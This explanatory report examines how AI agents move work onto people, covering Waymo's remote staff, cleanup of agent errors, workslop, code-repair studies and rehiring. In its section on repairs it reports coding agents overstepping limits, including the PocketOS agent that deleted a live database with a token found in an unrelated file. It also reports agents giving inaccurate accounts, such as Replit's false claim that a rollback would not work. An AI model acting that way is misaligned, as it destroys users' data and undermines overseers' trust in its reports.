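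The next outages hit the online store in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. The Financial Times had seen an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted that line before the meeting the document was prepared for. CNBC reported a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

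Amazon says that only one of these incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one too, a person was in the loop, an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the scale of the damage to its own systems, which let one team's error spread further than it should have.

Reports also conflict about whether Amazon added a sign-off rule. Tom's Hardware reported that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes before release. Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers need no such approval, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. NDTV, citing Business Insider, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires two reviews and written documentation for every change to 335 critical retail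 systems.

Both sides could be right here too. As described, the reset applies to changes in certain systems whether a person or an AI wrote them, so it isn't a rule about AI. That distinction hardly matters to the engineers who review the changes. If a change to one of those systems used to need one reviewer, it now needs two, while the company is also encouraging its engineers to write code faster with AI.

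### Remote driving and remote advice

Companies that run driverless cars can share standby staff across far more machines. Their remote staff may do two different jobs. In remote driving, a person watches video from the car and steers, brakes and accelerates. In remote advice, the car stops or slows and sends a person a question, such as whether it may go around a parked truck. The car's software still does the driving and can reject the person's answer.

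Network delay matters much more for remote driving. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, the remote driver of a car traveling at 30 miles an hour sees where it was more than three meters earlier. The driver's command then takes time to travel back. A stationary car waiting for advice is in less danger from the same delay.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. His office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Most said their staff only advise. Tesla said its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some of Waymo's US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane, but had done so only in training.

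The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on delays when staff advise a car rather than drive it. These figures cover only network delay. A car also has to wait for someone to be free, look at the scene and choose an answer, which is likely to take seconds or longer.

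Advice can still cause harm, although all seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. Markey's office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that, while driving itself, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car requests help when its software is uncertain, so it may be poorly equipped to recognize a bad answer.

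### Forty-three cars per person

Waymo has disclosed the most about its staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. The workers in the Philippines hold local driver's licenses, not US ones. Waymo was the only company in Senator Markey's inquiry that used staff abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a specially trained US team responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing.

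There are 43 vehicles for each person on duty. The workers respond only when a car sends a request, rather than watching the cars continuously. If each worker helps one car at a time, at most 70 cars, or 2.3% of the fleet, can get help at once.

Waymo's other figures give a rough estimate of the remote assistance needed per ride. Its cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. A taxi driver works for the whole ride and the drive to the next passenger, so remote assistance takes a small fraction of the labor it replaces. The estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars. Covering 70 seats around the clock takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

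The ratio is a poor measure of how hard these people work, because that depends on how often cars send requests for help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office. With 43 cars per person, a worker could get one request an hour or one a minute. The ratio also doesn't show how many of the 3,000 vehicles are on the road at a given time. At night each worker may have far fewer than 43 cars to support, and at the evening peak almost that many.

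An average ratio also doesn't show the risk that many cars will need help at once. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, 700 cars stop and send a request for help, and each request takes a worker one minute. If all 70 workers work only on these requests, they clear 70 cars a minute, and the last cars wait about nine minutes for help. On an ordinary day, the same staff could answer 700 requests spread over several hours with no queue.

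When traffic lights went dark in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals, and that a spike in requests had created a backlog, delayed answers and added to congestion. A company can employ enough people for such a day and leave people idle the rest of the year, or it can program the cars to send fewer requests. The second option is cheaper but gives up a human check in unusual conditions, when the software is most likely to be wrong.

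On-call engineers are harder to pool than the remote workers who assist driverless cars. A worker in Manila can use the same training to answer questions about a parked truck in Phoenix or Austin, while an expert on Meta's traffic routing may know little about its advertising database. Standby teams should therefore shrink faster for cars than for computer systems, unless agents also supply the specialist knowledge that engineers lack.

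### Human labor sold as automation

Waymo's remote staff became widely known only when US lawmakers began asking about them. In other cases, companies have deliberately kept people out of sight. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay based on a year of fieldwork in a robotics lab, describes a speaker who asked a humanoid robot for a hug on stage. The audience applauded, unaware that a person nearby was controlling its every movement with a headset and a controller. At a robot race, four engineers accompanied one machine around the course. Two held up a frame in case it fell and two steered, but the camera showed only the robot. In the lab, repairs often took several days to two weeks, and the engineers thought this too ordinary to mention.

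A stage demonstration may mislead an audience without breaking any law, but two American cases raised legal issues because investors were relying on the claims. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had made misleading statements about a voice system that takes orders at drive-throughs. Presto had said the system eliminated human order taking, when the vast majority of orders needed a person to step in. It had also failed to disclose that another company owned and ran the speech technology in its early units. The SEC ordered Presto to stop such violations but imposed no fine.

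In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million from investors after telling them that Nate's AI could complete purchases on any shopping site. Prosecutors alleged that Nate's actual automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand. The SEC also brought a civil case. If the allegations are true, Nate only moved the work from shoppers to contractors.

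Both companies were accused of lying about using people, not of using them. A restaurant chain could reasonably buy a system in which remote workers take most of the orders, if it knew that was how the system worked. A service that needs a person for nearly every order has labor costs that grow in proportion to its sales, so an investor who believes the software does the work will expect higher profits than the service can make.

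Waymo's published numbers rule out anything like the Nate allegations. If people were secretly driving its cars, Waymo would need about one person for every car in motion, but it has one for every 43 cars in its fleet. Waymo has disclosed how many people are standing by and where they sit, but not how often a car needs one of them, which regulators and passengers would also need to know to judge how autonomous the cars are.

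## Repairing what agents get wrong

Some errors get past everyone who reviews an agent's work or stands by while it runs. The coding agent Devin added a line to Firecrawl, a popular open-source program, that used an undefined variable. A function that users could call crashed when it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of several examples of errors that people repaired later.

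A reviewer could have deleted the mistake in seconds, but cleanup takes longer because people are already using the faulty code. Anyone who called the function in those 42 days had to work out whether the fault was in their own code or Firecrawl's, and some may have written workarounds. The person making the repair often didn't delegate the task, so they may first have to find out what the agent was supposed to do.

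### The steps of a cleanup

Suppose a wholesaler's agent enters the wrong tax rate for one region, and 400 invoices go out over three weeks before a customer complains. Someone has to recognize that the error goes beyond one invoice, then find its cause and every affected invoice. Restoring the old rate fixes future invoices, but the company still has to reissue the ones already sent and refund customers who overpaid. It also has to notify those customers, and perhaps the tax authority.

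| Step | What logs and backups can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Trigger alerts for crashes and missing data | Notice results that are wrong but look normal |
| Trace | Show which action made the change, and when | Find out who relied on the result elsewhere |
| Undo | Restore an earlier version | Decide which later changes to keep |
| Correct | Supply sound records for redoing calculations | Reconstruct missing records and settle disputes |
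| Notify | Supply a list of affected accounts | Explain the error and answer replies |

Undoing a mistake benefits most from catching it early, provided the company prepared for it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends techniques that databases already use, such as recording every operation before applying it and keeping old versions of data. Without a backup, a permanently deleted file can't be recovered. Even with a backup, the company loses more the longer it waits to restore it. The wholesaler could restore yesterday's price list and lose almost nothing, but restoring one from three weeks ago would also erase three weeks of valid changes.

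### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the first 30 hours. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups stored with the volume seemed to be gone too.

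Crane noticed the loss quickly and had alerted two senior people at Railway within ten minutes. He could also trace the immediate cause fairly easily, because he had the exact command. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, but this explanation is weaker evidence than the command, because a model can give a plausible but false account of its actions.

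An agent can also be wrong about whether people can undo its mistakes. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025).

At PocketOS, undoing the damage took much longer than finding it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the whole day helping these businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He also expected weeks of work on billing, because the payment system was still charging newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

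Railway then recovered everything. In the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane had confirmed the recovery. He had estimated weeks of billing work before the recovery, so the actual work was probably shorter. But PocketOS had been operating from the old backup until then, and somebody probably had to merge the new bookings with the recovered ones.

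Much of the manual reconstruction therefore happened because nobody could tell Crane in time that a usable backup existed. Railway's customers may not all have had the same chance of recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread from 2026, a Railway employee told a customer whose volume had been deleted on April 13 that deletions made through this interface were permanent. It is unclear whether an agent caused that deletion, or whether the publicity around Crane's post affected his own case.

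Paying for faster support can shorten recovery. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how, in March 2026, Claude Code deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site with a course platform, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. AWS restored the data within 24 hours after the site's founder upgraded to a plan with faster support.

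Railway now gives customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through this interface, as it already did for deletions on its dashboard. Replit has separated its development databases from live ones. If these safeguards work, repairing a similar mistake should take a few minutes instead of a weekend, but they only help with deleted data. Someone would still have to correct a wrong invoice or a misleading email with the person who received it.

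### Workslop

A report that reads well but leaves out an essential fact can pass through several people before anyone notices, while a missing database is hard to overlook. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task.

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, surveyed online in August and September 2025, had received workslop in the previous month. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) gives the share as 41% and the average time to deal with each incident as one hour and 56 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents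 had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them.

BetterUp estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are based on workers' own estimates of their time and on their self-reported salaries. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem, and its infographic about the survey ends by promoting its platform as a solution.

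Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, told the journalist Jacobs that the two hours was only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. Most of that time would therefore have gone to a colleague's work anyway. The $9 million appears to come from multiplying $186 a month by 12 and by the 41% of employees affected. Counting only the extra 20 minutes would reduce it to about $1.6 million. Neither figure subtracts the time that senders saved.

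*Workslop*, a research paper based on a representative survey of 962 US desk workers, found that a similar share, 38%, had received workslop, and that recipients lost an average of 3.4 hours a month to it. Of those surveyed, 52.7% admitted sending at least some. Sending was more common among people whose employers encouraged AI use and among those who had little choice about using it. The surveys are good evidence that AI can move work from sender to recipient. But they don't show how much of that work comes from agents, because the definition of workslop covers anything made mostly with AI, including text from an ordinary chatbot.

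*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about working with colleagues and AI, including what they expect from people who send them AI-supported work. Respondents expected the sender to have read the work, checked its claims and understood it well enough to defend it. Having another AI model check it did not count. One employee said that "the bottleneck has shifted from generating to verifying".

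In another follow-up, published in Harvard Business Review in June 2026, Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport argued that such errors accumulate. They called the result "knowledge decay", in which employees base new work on unreliable documents until they stop trusting the company's records. This would make errors much harder to trace, because one mistake could spread to many later documents. But The Next Web points out that nobody has tested the idea in a controlled study.

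### How often people fix agents' code

Code is easier to study than reports because its version history records every change. Researchers can follow a line from the day it was merged until someone alters or deletes it, then check whether that change fixed a bug.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared how often agents' and human-written lines of code were changed in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no significant difference overall, but agents' lines received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code.

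*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted pull requests instead of lines. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a fix within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work. The agent that had made the original change submitted 69.6% of these fixes, and people submitted 27.4%. People may have contributed to the agents' fixes too, because a pull request would appear under the agent's name even if a person had noticed the bug, worked out its cause and told the agent to fix it.

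Other research finds no extra maintenance. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects, and none of its analyses found that people or agents modified agents' code sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then analyzed code from the same collection of projects in 88 ways to test whether the choice of method explained why studies disagree. Code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, the study found no difference within the same projects, but it had too little data to detect a difference smaller than about threefold.

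Rahman and colleagues also challenge the finding that agents' code needs more bug fixes. Simple rules based on words such as "fix" in a change's description can misclassify a formatting update as a repair. Language models' labels matched human judgments much more often than the rules' labels did. After correcting for the models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of changes fixed a defect, both for agents' code and for human code. Xia and Miller had relied mainly on rules and used a language model for unclear cases, but their labels agreed closely with a hand-checked sample of 100 changes, so the dispute is not settled.

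*Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment from 2025, directly measured how long developers took to extend other people's code. It had 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Developers working without AI extended code that others had written with or without AI assistants. Whether the original code was written with AI made no significant difference to how long they took or to the quality of the result. This is stronger evidence about working time than counts of changed lines, which can't distinguish a one-minute fix from a two-day one. But the original developers had worked alongside their assistants, so they probably understood the code better than someone who delegates a whole task to an agent.

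Long survival is weak evidence that code is good, and so is the steady revert rate that He and colleagues found. Developers may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it safely.

Even if agents' code is no worse per line, a company that produces more code will have more to repair. At Xia and Miller's rates, bug fixes would alter about 2,700 of 100,000 human-written lines within 180 days. For 200,000 lines, they would alter about 5,400 at the human rate and 8,000 at the agents' rate. More than half of the increase from 2,700 to 8,000 comes from the additional code.

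Weaker review may add to later repair work. Xia and Miller found that for each 10-point increase in the share of pull requests a project merged without review, agents' lines were changed about 6% more often relative to human-written lines. Projects that skip review may have other poor practices, so more review might not have prevented the changes.

### Technical debt and security flaws

Some problems don't cause an immediate failure but make later work slower or riskier. Developers call these technical debt. Liu and colleagues ran automated checks on code before and after 302,600 changes made with AI tools. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Most of these problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain. In total, the changes fixed about 7,000 more code smells than they introduced.

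Security was worse, with AI-assisted changes introducing about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Of all the problems Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was about the same for problems over nine months old as for those under three months old, so a problem that survives the first few months may well stay for a long time. The study had no human comparison group, and about 14% of the problems in a hand-checked sample were false alarms.

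Xia and Miller found that agents' code triggered 14% more security warnings per line than people's code, and 51% more of the most serious kind. Automated tools produced these warnings, and attackers could not necessarily exploit every flaw they flagged.

Repairing a security flaw can involve much more than editing the code. In one of Microsoft's open-source projects, Copilot added a function that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which might have let an attacker read private data. The flaw remained for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote the code. The rewrite prevents future attacks, but anyone who ran the program in those weeks would have to search their logs to learn whether an attack had already happened. If one had, they might also have to notify the people whose data was exposed.

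### Costs passed to customers

The rental businesses that relied on PocketOS had not chosen to use a coding agent. Crane wrote that every one of them was doing emergency manual work while their customers stood at the counter. Those hours would not appear in PocketOS's payroll or in the records of the companies that supplied the agent and the hosting.

The same can happen with smaller mistakes. Suppose a customer service agent refunds 200 people too little. Each spends 45 minutes finding the error, waiting on the phone and explaining it, and an employee needs five minutes to correct the payment. The company records about 17 hours of work on the corrections, while its customers spend 150. If half of them never complain, the company records half as many hours, although 100 people are still owed money. A company that looks only at its own hours will therefore spend too little on preventing such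 errors.

Cases like PocketOS show that these costs exist, but not how large they are across all deployments. They could be especially high in public services, where people can't switch to another provider. Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) describes how Dutch tax authorities used algorithms to flag families for suspected benefit fraud. They wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and made them repay money they did not owe, which pushed some into debt or bankruptcy. Those algorithms were not AI agents, but a government that uses agents to make similar decisions could cause the same harm. Families that had already gone bankrupt would need more than a refund to recover.

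## New jobs, staffing and rehiring

Much of the relocated work goes to existing employees. A developer reviews more pull requests, a Taobao worker supervises the agent between her own chats, and a rental clerk rebuilds lost bookings. Companies also hire specialists, bring back experienced workers, and pay freelancers and contractors. These choices affect whether someone who loses a job to an agent has a realistic chance of getting one of the new ones.

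### What service managers report

The broadest figures come from customer service. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 service managers in September and October 2025 and 275 in July and August 2026. It published some results from the first survey in December (Gartner, 2025) and more in April (Gartner, 2026). *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported the results of the second.

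| Managers who said their organization... | Autumn 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| had cut service staff because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| was moving staff into other service roles | 75% | 71% |
| was hiring, or had hired, AI specialists | 42% | Over half |

The share of organizations that had cut staff barely changed, and with samples this small, a difference of a few points could be chance. In the 2026 survey, organizations that made cuts reduced their staff by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If those organizations were of typical size, AI eliminated about 3.5% of service jobs across all the organizations surveyed (0.21 × 16.7%).

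That figure may understate what is coming, because managers mostly shrink their teams slowly. In 2025, 63% said they were reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left. In 2026, 45% reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving staff to other parts of the business, while only 20% used forced cuts. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that the indirect methods take time to work. A company that shrinks this way dismisses nobody, but people who would have applied for the vacant jobs have to look elsewhere.

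The remaining staff also get more to do. In the 2025 survey, 85% of managers were adding tasks and responsibilities to frontline jobs. Gartner describes this as a shift toward higher-value work, but the published results don't list the tasks or show whether pay also rose. Some of the new duties could be supervising agents and handling the exceptions they create.

All of these figures come from managers, who know whether their teams shrank but have to judge how much AI had to do with it. Gartner's analysts think that broader economic conditions influenced most of the recent cuts. The firm also sells advice on these decisions, so it has a reason to present them as difficult. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of organizations in the 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI.

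### Rehiring so far and rehiring forecasts

In the 2026 survey, 7% of the 275 managers (about 19) said their organizations had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% said theirs planned to within 18 months. If all the organizations that rehired had made their earlier cuts because of AI, they would be a third of those that cut staff for that reason, but the published results don't establish that they did.

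In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts would rehire by 2027, for similar work under different job titles. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. The first figure is a share of companies, while the second is a share of the employees replaced. A company that dismisses 100 people and rehires ten would count toward the first forecast, even though 90 of the jobs are still gone.

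Other surveys report higher numbers. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a Robert Half survey in which 32% of US hiring managers had rehired for a role they had cut because of AI. That would include managers who refilled only one post, and Robert Half, a recruitment firm, earns money when companies hire. Illingworth also cites a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software. In that survey, 39% of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. Some of them may have dismissed the wrong people rather than too many.

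### Commonwealth Bank's reversed cuts

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would eliminate 90 roles, but it reversed its cuts within weeks. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of the roles were on a customer inquiries line where a new voice bot would take over. The bank had said AI reduced the number of calls reaching its staff.

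The union's members disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders told to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not be open about its call figures. In August the bank told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologized and let the 45 workers stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout.

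The bot may well have taken some calls while the total still rose. But even the reduction the bank claimed, which Illingworth gives as 2,000 calls a week, looks too small to justify the cuts. Forty-five people on 38-hour weeks work 1,710 hours, so each of those calls would have had to take about 51 minutes of paid time. Breaks and gaps between calls account for part of that, but probably not most of it.

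The case is small, since the bank had about 2,400 contact center staff, and it shows how a company can misjudge demand more than how well the bot worked. The workers could keep their current jobs, so they weren't rehired in the usual sense. Without a union to challenge the call figures, they might have left before the bank noticed its mistake.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Sources differ on how Ford added engineers to its quality work. The case is often told as a simple reversal. Illingworth writes that the company let go of veteran engineers who checked quality, gave their work to automated systems, and put 350 engineers back on quality in June 2026. By Ford's own account, reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, the company hired them over three years, and some came from suppliers. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray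 Beard’ Engineers* describes many of them as former employees but gives no exact share. In its own announcement, Ford (2026) puts the number at roughly 300.

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly assumed that feeding its design requirements into AI would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, its chief operating officer, said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Neither described these systems as AI agents, so the case is only indirect evidence about agents.

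The veterans now run mandatory weekly reviews of designs that have not yet reached the factory, looking for parts that might fail. Ford keeps them free of daily production schedules so they can do this. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. All of this work depends on having seen many earlier designs go wrong.

Ford has kept using AI for inspection. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check things such as hose and electrical connections, and alert an operator who can correct a fault before the part moves on. In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. The veterans may deserve much of the credit, but Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, worked more closely with suppliers and expanded its software testing. It still expects more than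 $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year.

### Where Salesforce's support staff went

Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, cut far more jobs and has not reversed the decision. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had reduced support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. Benioff said AI agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*).

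If the agents' conversations replaced ones that people used to have, 56% of the workforce remained to handle half of the conversations. The remaining staff could keep up only if their conversations were at most slightly harder than average, which would be surprising if the agents took the easy half. However, customers may ask an agent questions they would never have brought to a person, in which case the agents replaced fewer than 1.5 million human conversations. The numbers also come from a company that uses its own results to advertise its agents.

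What happened to the 4,000 people is only partly clear. A Salesforce spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company no longer needed to fill support engineer vacancies and had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. On its website, Salesforce says the support team shrank through attrition and redeployment. But Customer Experience Dive lists Salesforce among companies that laid off customer service workers.

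Even if "hundreds" means 999, more than 3,000 positions, a third of the original team, disappeared in some other way. Some people may have resigned and others may have lost their jobs, but the company did not break down the figure in these statements. In its account of the redeployment, Salesforce reports that hiring managers often considered the former support engineers some of their best hires. This describes only the people who got new jobs inside the company, and they were probably the easiest to place.

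Salesforce says it is also adding thousands of roles in sales and professional services. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company was hiring mostly in sales, while its number of engineers had stayed at around 15,000 for about two years. A company's total headcount can therefore hold steady or grow while most of the people in one department have to find something else to do.

### Specialists and agent supervisors

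The new specialists' job titles are easier to find than their duties. Salesforce lists deployment strategists, AI conversation designers, AI architects and forward deployed engineers, who build custom AI systems with customers. Judging by the titles, most of these people design and install agents, and few spend most of their time monitoring agents or taking over failed cases.

TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* quotes Benioff describing an "omni channel supervisor" that helps AI agents and people work together. He may have meant software rather than a job, because Salesforce sells a monitoring console called Omni Supervisor.

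Gartner's surveys count the organizations that hired specialists, not the specialists themselves, so a department that hired one person counts the same as one that hired 50. Without a systematic comparison of job advertisements, there is no good basis for describing the typical pay, hours or authority of an agent supervisor.

Where researchers have observed supervision directly, as at Taobao, it was usually part of an existing job. Even a complete count of job advertisements for supervisors would miss this work, because a company doesn't need to advertise when it adds supervision to an existing job.

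### Freelancers who clean up AI output

Small businesses often have no staff who can fix AI output, so they hire freelancers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarizes data that three online marketplaces gave The Guardian. On Freelancer.com, listings for correcting AI output rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide. Upwork reported a 70% rise in such jobs over a year. On Fiverr, searches for "AI cleanup" services grew more than twentyfold from 2023 to 2026.

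These figures measure different things over different periods. Freelancer.com looked for phrases such as "correct AI" and "AI hallucination", so it would miss a client who asked for help with a bad logo without saying AI had made it. Part of the increase may come from clients becoming more open about using AI. Graphic design was the largest category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Much of the AI output being corrected probably came from ordinary chatbots and image generators rather than agents.

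Freelancers' main complaint about pay is that clients assume a repair will be quick. The illustrator Todd Van Linda turned down a client who offered about $500 to fix 13 to 15 pictures for a children's book and expected each to take around 15 minutes. At Van Linda's rate of $65 an hour, $500 covers roughly half an hour per picture. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, needed two to three hours for each card in an AI-generated tarot deck. If each book illustration had taken that long, the job would have paid between $11 and $19 an hour.

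*Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched* (Al-Sibai) recounts interviews from 2025 in which freelance writers also said that clients pay less for fixing AI copy than for original writing. Clients may think they have already paid for most of the work, but a freelancer who has to redraw a hand or check every sentence saves little by starting from the AI draft.

Falling demand for original work makes it harder to refuse such offers. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the fields most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Profiles, education, job history and ratings became weaker predictors of who got hired, while hourly rate became a stronger one. A long record of good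 work therefore seems to protect freelancers less from cheaper competitors than it did before.

Freelancers disagree about how long the cleanup work will last. Kym Dunbar, a writer and editor, expects much of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years. A graphic designer from Spain thinks AI will match her at logos and packaging within a year or two. Van Linda has stopped taking cleanup jobs and says clients unhappy with AI now come to him for hand-drawn pictures.

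### How the new jobs compare with the old

Salesforce's support department has far fewer new jobs than old ones, unless the thousands of new roles in sales and services count as replacements. Gartner's survey results don't allow the same comparison for customer service as a whole. A center with 500 employees that made the average cut would lose about 84 jobs and have to hire as many specialists to make up for them, but the survey gives only the share of organizations that hired any.

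The freelance listings also represent less work than their growth suggests. If each of the 10,760 listings led to 20 hours of paid work, which is a guess, they would total about 215,000 hours, or a year's work for about 110 full-time workers. Even at 100 hours each, they would equal fewer than 600 full-time jobs. Other marketplaces add to this, but many listings never lead to a hire.

There is little evidence on pay outside freelance work. Gartner's surveys and the statements from Ford and Salesforce don't compare wages before and after a move. Gartner forecasts that rehiring will often cost more, but returning workers won't necessarily earn more, because companies also have to pay for recruitment and training.

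Some of the new work is in other countries, as with Waymo's remote staff in the Philippines. Information Age reports that Commonwealth Bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India months after dismissing hundreds of Australian workers, although AI was not clearly the cause. People who lose work to an agent in one country may have no way to apply for the supervision jobs in another.

The skills employers want don't match well with those of the workers AI agents replace. Ford wanted engineers with decades of experience in vehicle design, and Salesforce is mainly looking for people who can sell. Someone who spent three years answering routine calls has neither qualification, though some of Salesforce's support engineers moved into sales.

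IBM plans to hire people without years of experience, unlike Ford's veterans and Salesforce's new specialists. According to Illingworth, IBM's internal agent answers 94% of employees' questions about human resources without passing them to a person. In February 2026 the company nevertheless announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that "we're being told AI can do". An announcement is weaker evidence than a count of people hired, and the new recruits may do different work from the people who used to answer those questions.

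## How much human time is saved

To work out how much human time an agent saves, a company has to add up all the human time that a set of cases takes with the agent and compare it with the time such cases took before. The saving can't be worked out from counts of jobs lost and created, because hours also move to customers, contractors and people whose job titles stay the same.

### A formula for net human time

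For N cases, net human time is:

H = F + N(m + e·t_e + c·t_c)

F is the time spent on upkeep, such as maintaining the agent's instructions, and doesn't depend on the number of cases, N. Each case takes m minutes of instructing, monitoring and review. A share e of the cases escalates to a person, who spends t_e minutes on each. A share c needs cleanup, which takes t_c minutes per case. Without the agent, people would spend t_0 minutes on each case, so the agent saves time only if H, the total human time spent with the agent, is less than N·t_0.

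Suppose a company handles 1,000 cases a month at 10 minutes each, or 10,000 minutes. It then deploys an agent that finishes 80% of the cases without escalation.

| Part of the formula | Invented values | Minutes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep (F) | 600 minutes | 600 |
| Instructing, monitoring and review (N·m) | 1 minute per case | 1,000 |
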